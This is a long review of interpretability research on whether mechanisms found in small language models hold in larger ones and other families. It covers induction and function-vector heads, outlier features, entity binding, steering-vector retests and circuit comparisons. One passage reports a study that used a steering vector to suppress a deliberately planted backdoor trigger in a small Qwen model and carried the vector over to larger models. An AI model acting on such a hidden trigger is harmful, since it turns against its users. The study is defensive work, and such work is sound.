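Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival candidate mechanism, function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and ends with "big:", literal copying can't supply the answer "small" because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. A function-vector head passes on the information that the task is to give opposites.

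To find such heads, one averages a head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a^t$. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average in place of the head's own output. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}=P\left(y\mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a^t\right)-P\left(y\mid\tilde p\right),$$

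where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $a$ the head's output.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed the top 1–20% of either induction heads or function-vector heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy, but heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so some of the removed heads might have mattered for their function vectors. They therefore repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they instead kept the top induction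 heads, removing function-vector heads still had a large effect. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because their score measures a head's effect on answers to prompts with examples, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, but ranking heads by their effect on answers is still more likely to pick heads whose removal matters.

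### How the choice of measure affects the verdict

Olsson and colleagues had measured something else under the same name. Their score compares the average loss at the 50th and the 500th token of a text. With the sign that Yin and Steinhardt use, it is

$$D=L_{50}-L_{500}.$$

Copying helps to predict names and phrases that recur in a text, so one would expect induction heads to affect $D$. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered $D$ more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original claim therefore partly holds under its own measure but does not hold for learning a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues had pointed out both meanings of in-context learning in 2022. They chose the loss-based one because it was more general, and expected it to correlate on average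 with performance on specific tasks.

The latest comparison is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026). They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, all based on a 36-layer design with 3 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training. The third had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed performance on tasks learned from examples in the prompt (few-shot performance) more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to $D$. The disagreement Yin and Steinhardt found between the two measures therefore also appears in models other than the ones they studied.

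The training recipe also affected the result. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from just two heads in the original four layers. A prediction about how much a model relies on induction heads would have to account for how the model acquired its depth.

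A model can score better on $D$ than another model and still predict worse, because $D$ measures how much the loss falls between early and late tokens, not how low it is. Their looped model's loss fell more than the ordinary model's but was still higher at the end of the text. In the same way, a model whose loss falls from 3.2 to 2.6 scores better than one whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, although the second predicts better at both positions.

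Training order also complicates the verdict. In Pythia, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), long after induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had worried about rival mechanisms that form in the same early burst as induction heads, but function-vector heads formed later and gradually. Many of them began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training. Removing them from a trained model isn't enough, because the model may have needed them earlier to develop the function-vector heads that replaced them.

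Later work has also divided both categories. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separates heads that copy individual tokens from "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words. The token-copying heads are vital for repeating nonsense, while the concept-level heads do word-level translation. If concept-level heads count as induction heads, some of Olsson and colleagues' looser hypothesis still holds, but then the prefix-matching score on random tokens is a poor way to find the heads that matter.

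Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the correct answer and others suppress it. On one rule-learning task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporters lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the suppressors raised them by 0.29, and removing both barely changed them. Ablating a whole category of heads can therefore hide strong effects that cancel out. Removing only the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

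Most of the disagreement in this case comes from using different measures, and some comes from differences in model size. The disagreement doesn't involve very large models. Yin and Steinhardt's largest model is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in which Olsson and colleagues looked for examples, and the ranking of the two kinds of head could change again in models with far more than 7 billion parameters.

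### Outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters

The second case began as an engineering problem. Developers save memory by quantizing models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. A common method scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them all to whole numbers. If the largest original number is 3, the values that can be stored are about 0.02 apart. If it is 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and everything below about 0.24 becomes zero. A few extreme values can therefore destroy most of the information in the rest.

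Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that this rounding did little harm in smaller models but ruined larger ones, and traced the damage to a few coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero, at most seven in any model, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 600–1,000%, while setting random coordinates to zero raised it by 0.1%.

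Dettmers and colleagues saw a jump in outlier features at about 6.7 billion parameters, but when they plotted the same data against perplexity, the jump became a gradual curve. The number of outlier features rose steadily as perplexity fell, but not as the number of parameters grew. They therefore had reason to be cautious about the natural prediction that every transformer above that size would have such outliers. They concluded that size was only one of several causes, and that trends in smaller models might reveal outliers before the jump.

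The sudden change may also be partly due to the choice of models. Dettmers and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models, five from Meta, and EleutherAI's GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The comparison between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters is therefore between GPT-J and a Meta model, which differ in training data and software. They also tuned their definition of an outlier to these models, setting the 25% threshold so that the smallest model would have exactly one.

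In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) asked whether the accuracy lost to quantization came from model size or from training. They repeatedly trained the same 6-billion-parameter architecture, changing one or two settings at a time. Quantization lowered accuracy by 0.09% when weight decay was 0.1 and by 1.36% when it was 0.001. The number format used in training also mattered. In the layer they compared, the model trained in fp16 had 6.9 times as much rounding error as the one trained in bfloat16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

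The researchers then used the most favourable settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. On three tests, the largest model lost 0.01% of its accuracy after quantization, while Meta's OPT-66B lost about 42%. A transformer well above 6.7 billion parameters can therefore avoid a large loss of accuracy from quantization, which refutes the general prediction.

The experiments are less conclusive about why OPT had the problem. None of the settings that gave usable models at 6 billion parameters came close to a loss of 42%, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't train a 52-billion-parameter model with unfavourable settings. OPT also differs from their model in data and other respects. Size is also relevant. They first tried their experiments at 410 million parameters, saw very little damage from quantization, and moved to the larger size. A researcher with only the small models would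 have concluded that these settings didn't matter.

The two studies also used different measures. With Dettmers and colleagues' cut-off of 6, Ahmadian and colleagues found no outlier features in any of their variants, including those that lost more accuracy under quantization. Other versions of the definition did not clearly track this loss either. The number of outlier features is therefore not a reliable measure of how much accuracy a model loses when quantized.

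Later studies have mostly tracked massive activations in the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that these occur only in intermediate layers. This is consistent with the finding of outliers in every layer, because Dettmers and colleagues examined the normalized inputs to attention and MLP blocks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which massive activations did not form when attention had explicit bias parameters, so architecture, as well as training, can prevent them. Their position relative to the attention sink also varies across model families. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), they appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

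Some evidence still favours model size and length of training as the explanation for outliers. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers grew steadily worse across three successive vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. But these models differ in more than the amount of training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of scale and training recipe the way Ahmadian and colleagues' runs did.

### Entity binding in longer lists

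If a prompt states that Ann loves pie and Bob loves jam, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which food. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a shared vector, called a binding ID, to the activations of each name and its partner. They tested this with interventions and found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined.

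In short lists, such binding looks like retrieval by position. When asked who loves jam, the model finds that jam is in the second pair and returns the name from that pair. This suggested that models would also retrieve by position in longer lists, because a position number works as well for the tenth pair as for the second.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks with more entities. Retrieval by position became unreliable in the middle of the list. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that finds the name through the word bound to it and one that uses a direct pointer to the name. The mixture was consistent enough that a formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' output probabilities.

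The earlier account was incomplete rather than wrong, and the harder task showed what was missing. On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. They could have discovered the other two without a larger model by adding names to the list and designing interventions under which the mechanisms give different answers.

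### A multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Researchers also developed the methods of circuit analysis on small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) tested whether those methods still work in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the correct answer's text to its letter.

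Lieberum and colleagues used direct logit attribution, attention patterns and interventions on activations to find a small set of attention heads and MLPs that determine the output, and these methods scaled well. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and promote it. For questions with the usual labels, the researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values into a few dimensions without loss of performance. The compressed queries and keys partly encoded a label's place in the list, such as "second item".

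If the heads relied only on an answer's position in the list, the same explanation should hold when random letters replace A, B, C and D. It held only partly, so the heads must also use other information. This test changed the inputs to the same model. The study therefore supports the methods at 70 billion parameters, but it can't show whether explanations found in small models fail because of size, since it didn't start with an explanation of this circuit from a small model.

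### Small models as guides to large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that small models are reliable enough to build regulation on. They propose requiring any laboratory that releases a leading model to also release an "analog model" with 0.5–5% as many parameters. The analog would have a closely matching architecture, be trained on the same data with the same objectives, and be further trained to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the original.

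Oozeer and colleagues' main evidence comes from steering vectors. They used a steering vector to suppress a deliberately planted backdoor, a trigger that set off harmful behaviour, in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also trained a small network to translate activations from this model to a larger one. The translated vector reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. For seven kinds of behaviour, translated vectors usually came within 5–10% of vectors derived in the larger model.

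In a 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the token embeddings of two models and used it to translate steering vectors from one to the other. At every strength tested, seven vectors translated from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for that model.

These are successes across model sizes, and in one case across families. But in both, the researchers used the larger model to fit the translation, so the small model's direction was useful once they had access to the larger one. That is a weaker result than predicting the larger model's internals in advance. The largest model they steered had 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they found evidence of similar geometry among token embeddings but did not test steering.

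Other parts of the argument are weaker. Upadhyay and colleagues expect larger models to give each feature its own direction, but Liu and colleagues found evidence for strong superposition in language models up to about 70 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite several studies of training labels or compression, which provide little evidence about internal mechanisms.

Pythia offers a rough test of the proposal because its models share their data and recipe. Its 70-million-parameter model has about 1% as many parameters as its 6.9-billion-parameter one, which is within the proposed range. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two kinds of head matter about equally for few-shot learning in the smaller model, but that function-vector heads clearly dominate in the larger one, so the smaller model would have been a poor guide on this question. An actual analog would also learn to imitate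 the larger model's outputs, which might help, but Wang's cancelling heads show that models with similar outputs can have different internals.

A named mechanism sometimes recurs in other models without having to be redefined. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts with sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and identifies attention heads that pass on an instruction to add one. The same three groups of heads appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, although two heads in Mistral gave weaker signals. These models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and generalizing across similar sizes is easier than extrapolating to a much larger model.

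### Forecasting the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make numerical forecasts. They built Steerling-8B, a language model that routes part of its computation through a layer of labelled concepts. An additional component carries whatever the concepts don't capture. Researchers can therefore break down most of the model's predictions into contributions from named concepts, and can steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept.

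They first trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power and fitted the standard formula for loss,

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ here stands for the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fit predicted the loss of Steerling-8B within 0.11 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

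An error of 0.11 nats corresponds to a difference of about 12% in the typical probability assigned to the correct token. A forecast with that accuracy helps in planning a training run but is too coarse to rank designs with similar losses.

Madsen and colleagues made a more unusual kind of forecast, about interpretability. They tracked four properties, including how accurately the model recognizes concepts and how much of its prediction passes through them. All four improved with more computing power, and fits to smaller models predicted three of them within tight bounds for an 8-billion-parameter model.

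This is evidence that interpretability can be forecast when designers build it in. The concept layer has a known place, its labels are the same at every size, and the training objective rewards its use. The design ensured that the mechanism in the large model matched the one in the small models, so nobody had to check. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee for induction heads or binding mechanisms. The forecast also covered only one large model, which shared its recipe with the smaller ones, so it can't show how well the fit would work for another developer's design.

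### Why an average can be easier to forecast than a mechanism

Loss is an average over a great many predictions, and an average can change smoothly even if its parts change abruptly. Suppose a model can acquire 1,000 skills, each suddenly at a certain size, and these sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 million to 100 billion parameters. The share of skills acquired by a model with $N$ parameters is then

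$$\frac{\log_{10}N-7}{4}.$$

Someone with models of up to 1 billion parameters would see a straight line that reaches one half. Extending the line to 10 billion parameters correctly predicts three quarters, but it doesn't show which 250 skills come next. A claim about a named mechanism is like a claim about one of those skills.

Training also minimizes the loss directly, and it can do this through any mechanism that works. When Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia through training, individual heads started and stopped performing particular functions while performance stayed level. Function-vector heads could similarly replace induction heads without a break in the curves that Olsson and colleagues compared, so the smoothness of those curves was weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

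A cut-off can make a small change look large. If the largest value in every layer of a model rises from 5.8 to 6.2, the share of layers above a cut-off of 6 goes from 0 to 100%, even though the values grew by only 7%. Researchers often use cut-offs to identify mechanisms, such as when they decide whether a head counts as an induction head. Tracking the underlying score makes the trend easier to extrapolate.

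However, an average is safe to extrapolate only while the conditions behind it stay the same. Ahmadian and colleagues' runs show that changing the number format can alter how much quantization harms a model of a given size. Even a correct forecast of the smooth average loss is compatible with many different mechanisms.

### What caused the failures

The four cases failed for different reasons, and most for more than one.

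| Case | Size itself | Training recipe | Harder or different inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Their role in few-shot learning shrinks | Growing and looping increase reliance on them | Not the main issue | Two measures rank the heads differently |
| Outlier features | Effects of training settings hardly visible at 410 million parameters | Weight decay and number format matter | Not the main issue | Fixed cut-off doesn't track the damage |
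| Entity binding | Not the main issue | Not tested | Longer lists expose other mechanisms | Correct answers can't separate the mechanisms |
| Multiple choice | Not tested | Not tested | Random labels expose a partial explanation | Not the main issue |

Only the first two cases give direct evidence about size, and in both the effect of size is mixed with that of another difference. Using an analog model with the same recipe removes one source of these errors, but it can't rule out a mechanism that becomes important only in larger models. For that, researchers need several sizes of one family and a measure that works at each size. Longer lists, random labels and a second measure of in-context learning take much less work, because researchers can try them on the models they already have before predicting anything about larger ones.

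## Evidence from one test on many released families

To measure how much model families differ, researchers have to run the same test on models from many developers, including models that weren't used to develop the claim. These tests give the most direct evidence of whether the claim holds for an unexamined model, because released models differ in most of the ways a new one might. But when results differ between two families, the test rarely shows why, because the families differ in so many ways.

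### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. The retest covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's unembedding matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to predict the next token there. DoLa then ranks the plausible tokens by

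$$\log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)},$$

where $q_L$ is a token's probability after the last layer and $q_P$ its probability at an earlier layer $P$. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 35% as the capital of Australia, and at layer $P$ the figures were 30% and 5%. "Canberra" has grown sevenfold and "Sydney" by only a third, so DoLa picks "Canberra". But if both stood at 0.1% at layer $P$, both have grown by a factor of several hundred and "Sydney" still wins.

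Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, multiple-choice accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It fell most in Qwen 2 72B, from 44% to 39%. The paper's appendix gives other baselines for some models, which would turn one loss into a gain and one tie into a loss. On a second test, of news facts, Pythia lost three points. Llama 1 was the only model with a clear gain on both tests, and it comes from the only family that DoLa's inventors had reported on.

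Even for Llama 1, the original results overstated the benefit. The original evaluation added up scores that were always positive, so longer answers tended to score higher. With the scoring corrected, the share of probability on true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52 instead of 0.64.

DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually over the layers, so that an earlier layer offers a useful contrast. In most of the models, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until they rose at the same late layer, as in the second version of the Australian example. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that this might be due to the recent practice of ending pretraining with a second stage on better data. But when they checked OLMo, they found the same late rise after only 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage.

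The other two methods use a vector in place of the examples in a prompt. For a function vector, researchers sum the average outputs of the function-vector heads and add the result to the residual stream. For a task vector, they copy the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples and write it over the stream of a prompt without them. The study reports how much of the accuracy with five examples each vector recovers in a prompt with none, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. It doesn't count how many models improved or got worse with these methods.

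| Share of model–task pairs that recover at least | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The results in the last two rows are optimistic. For function vectors, the study tried every layer with eight strengths and up to eight head counts, which gives up to about 2,000 combinations in a 32-layer model. It scored them all on the same 50 word pairs and took the best result, so some of the gain over the original settings could be luck.

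The function vector method is based on the assumption that a small set of heads carries the task. In GPT-J, which the original study had examined closely, two of the 448 heads were nearly enough for naming capitals. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English also needed more heads than most other tasks. The task vector method is based on the assumption that the vector will have an effect at some layer. In some models it had no effect at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. The task vector method was more dependable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

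Da Silva and colleagues checked whether design features such as depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and type of attention explained the failures, and found no pattern. Further training for chat tended to make steering with function vectors work better and steering with task vectors work worse. Someone with a new model can therefore use the shares in the table as a rough forecast, but can't yet improve that forecast from the model's specifications.

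### Function-vector predictions stated in advance

Researchers usually report the results of such retests without recording what they had expected. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, gave an expected accuracy range for each of 12 tasks before running any experiments. The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them, which is simpler than the vectors in the retest.

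Nadaf expected the type of task to determine success, with lookups of stored words and facts working moderately well and operations on single characters failing. The character tasks therefore served as negative controls.

| Task | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Category of a word ("dog" to "animal") | 0.25–0.45 | 0.09 in base Llama, 0.90 in base Gemma |
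| Capitalize a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.41–0.87 in Llama and Gemma, 0.03–0.09 in Mistral |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Reverse a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.03–0.39 |

The prediction failed on two of the three negative controls, capitalizing and first letters. Nadaf counts word reversal as a success, but its highest value is almost five times the top of the predicted range.

An accuracy above 0.8 on the past tense looks like a success for function vectors, but because the ranges were written down in advance, it also counts against the theory that produced them. The same applies to the character tasks. A researcher who had seen the results first could easily have explained why capitalizing is simple for a language model and left it out of the controls. Nadaf suggests that large networks may handle characters by matching patterns over tokens, but readers can see that this explanation came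 after the results.

Nadaf predicted one range per task for all six models, so made no forecast about differences between families, which were large for capitalizing and for word categories. Each measured value was also the best over all layers and steering strengths, which pushes it upwards. How well a model already did the task without examples or steering was a better predictor. Within each model, this correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87, and researchers can measure it in a new model before trying to steer it.

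Nadaf also made a prediction about the logit lens, but in words rather than numbers, which made it easier to blur, and the paper states it in two ways. One version says the lens should fail to find the answer wherever steering fails, and the other says there should be many cases where the lens finds the answer and steering fails. Both versions did badly, because steering failed in only four of 72 combinations of task and model, and the lens found the answer in three of those four. Unexpectedly, steering worked in ten combinations where the lens found the answer at no layer. In base Llama, for example, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the correct token was among the lens's top ten at most 6% of the time. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations, so in those five the activations contained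 the information in a form the lens can't read.

An earlier result also did not hold in the larger sample. A preliminary study of three tasks in one model had found a correlation of −0.57 between the similarity of two function vectors and how well one worked in place of the other. Across 12 tasks and six models, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.13.

Successful steering also didn't imply a shared mechanism. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the logit lens's success rate in intermediate layers from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, on the tasks where the lens had failed, steering produced the right final answers but barely changed the lens's readings. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral but redirect later computation in the other two.

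### Which concepts can be steered

Nadaf's ten cases seem to conflict with Billa's results in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). Billa measured how often the logit lens gave the correct answer at its best layer, and found that this score predicted which of 24 concepts could be steered, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models.

Billa and Nadaf steer towards different things. Billa's vector is the difference between prompts with one particular answer, such as "Paris", and prompts with other answers. It can hardly raise the probability of "Paris" unless it points in a direction the output layer associates with "Paris", which is the kind of alignment the logit lens measures. Nadaf's vector represents a task, such as naming a capital, and the later layers still have to compute the answer. Consistent with this difference, Billa's vectors for facts worked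 in late layers, while many of Nadaf's worked best in early ones. Anyone making a prediction about steering in a new model has to specify which kind they mean.

Billa's score also carried over between families. The score measured in Gemma 2 2B predicted the steering effect in Qwen 7B with a correlation of 0.85 and in Llama 8B with 0.88. These correlations come from 24 sets of prompts that Billa built to a common pattern, each with two possible answers. The correlation was only 0.18 for five sets that were more varied.

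Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had found something similar for behaviours such as sycophancy in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured how strongly steering vectors worked on 40 datasets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. The two models' rankings of the datasets correlated at 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts were changed between making the vectors and using them. In both studies, the order of the concepts was more stable than one might expect from the retest by Da Silva and colleagues. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every vector worked half as well in a second model, the correlation would still be 1. One can therefore use a well-studied family to guess which concepts will be easiest to steer in a new one, but not how well steering will work. The average also hides failures on individual prompts. For several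 datasets, the vector shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts.

### Comparing two numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

All these tests concern methods for changing a model's output. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether families use the same circuit for a simple task. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and looked for the components that determine whether a model answers "Yes" or "No". The models were four Qwens with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All six were at least 98% accurate.

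To find the components, the researchers ran a prompt whose answer is "No", replaced one component's activation with the value it takes when the prompt's two numbers are swapped, and measured how far the output moved towards "Yes". A score of 1 means the replacement reproduces the whole difference in output between the two prompts.

In Qwen2.5-3B, heads 5 and 7 of layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head exceeded 0.08. A plot of the two main directions of variation in these heads' outputs separated the "Yes" prompts from the "No" prompts, but the same plot for the residual stream entering layer 24 did not. The researchers concluded that the heads create the signal instead of passing it on. Head 12 of layer 20 feeds both heads. One of the two then contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No".

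The other Qwen models had similar heads, two in Qwen3-1.7B and one each in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, always in the second half of the network. Only the two smallest models give much evidence that the connections between heads are also similar. The strongest connection had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

In Llama and Gemma, as in Qwen, changing the first digit of either number had a large effect. But the "Yes" and "No" prompts were already separate in the residual stream before the highest-scoring heads, from layer 13 in Llama and partly from layer 18 in Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads only amplify an existing signal, and that the computation is spread over many components.

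Their own scores support the second conclusion for Gemma but not for Llama. The top two heads scored 0.083 and 0.070 in Gemma, 0.232 and 0.090 in Llama, and 0.217 and 0.126 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the best head stood out more in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence on timing is also limited, because a plot of the two main directions can miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation. A probe trained on the stream entering the Qwen heads might have found one. Because the researchers found no clear set of heads in Llama or Gemma, they didn't trace connections in those models and so never tested them for the Qwen wiring. These two models were also the largest of the six and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned. The study gives good reason not to assume that the Qwen circuit exists in other families, but it doesn't establish what they do instead.

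### Grouped-query against multi-head attention

The type of attention is an obvious possible cause of any differences in circuits between families. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to contradict each other. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, and finds circuits concentrated in very few heads under grouped-query attention. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that single heads matter more under multi-head attention.

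| | *Architecture, Not Scale* | Usama and Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three Pythia and three Qwen2.5, 160 million to 7 billion parameters | Six models from four families, 1.5 to 3.2 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Who received the gift (John and Mary), induction on random tokens, recall of facts | 30 reasoning problems that the model solves |
| What they removed | In Qwen, a set of keys and values together with every query head that shares it | The output of one head |
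| Measure | Removals needed to do 80% of the possible damage | Largest share of answers that change after one removal |
| Grouped-query attention | 1–6 removals | 20% |
| Multi-head attention | 2–135 removals | 43–63% |

The unit of removal accounts for part of the first result. Six query heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and seven do in the other two Qwen models, so one removal in a Qwen model is comparable to removing six or seven heads from Pythia. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring heads for the John-and-Mary task were next to each other in a single layer, as expected if they shared the same keys and values.

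If we count query heads instead of removals, a large difference between Qwen and Pythia remains only for facts. For induction, the Qwen models needed two to six removals, which could mean up to 14 heads in the smallest model, 36 in the middle one and 42 in the largest. The two Pythia models that could do the task needed 22 and 28. For the John-and-Mary task, one removal in Qwen takes out six or seven heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. For facts, Qwen needed six or seven heads and Pythia needed 50 to 135 when each family was tested on facts that all its models knew. Even there, the critical heads in the two larger Qwen models are in the first layer, where removing them may damage the model's general processing of text. The paper's controls removed heads from other layers, so they can't rule this out.

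The second result has a more basic problem because it mislabels two models. Usama and Chang list Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B among four models with multi-head attention. But *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and only two sets of keys and values, which makes it grouped-query, and Da Silva and colleagues list Qwen2.5-3B as grouped-query too. With these labels corrected, the largest flip rates under grouped-query attention are 63%, 43%, 20% and 20%. The two models still labelled multi-head, SmolLM2-1.7B and Gemma 1 2B, have rates of 47% and 43%, well within that range. Each rate is also the maximum over many heads on only 30 problems, so a rate of 20% means six changed answers.

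Most of the conflict therefore disappears. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that one removal can damage it greatly, but they labeled its type of attention differently. Even with correct labels, both claims could be true, because a single query head might matter little while the keys and values it shares with other heads matter a great deal.

Neither study shows that the type of attention causes a difference. Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe. *Architecture, Not Scale* acknowledges this and proposes a test that would settle the question, which is to train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Until someone runs that test, a new model's attention type is a weak basis for predicting how concentrated its circuits will be.

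### A comparison with Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a controlled comparison, though with a much larger change of architecture. It compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Mamba reads text in order, and each layer updates a fixed-size running state at every token. Both models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, whereas tokenizers and training data usually differ between families.

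The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the layers of Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.68, whereas random features almost never averaged more than 0.20.

To interpret the 0.68, they repeated the search on pairs that differed less. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model from different seeds matched at 0.81. Autoencoders for two Pythia models trained from different seeds matched at 0.73. Replacing the transformer with Mamba therefore lowered the average by about 0.04 more than changing the model's seed did, while randomness in autoencoder training accounted for 0.19. The true effect of the architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which doubled the number of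 candidates for each match.

Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. Simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, matched better than abstract ones. Two features for the same abstract theme may respond most strongly to different examples of it, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the other model. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

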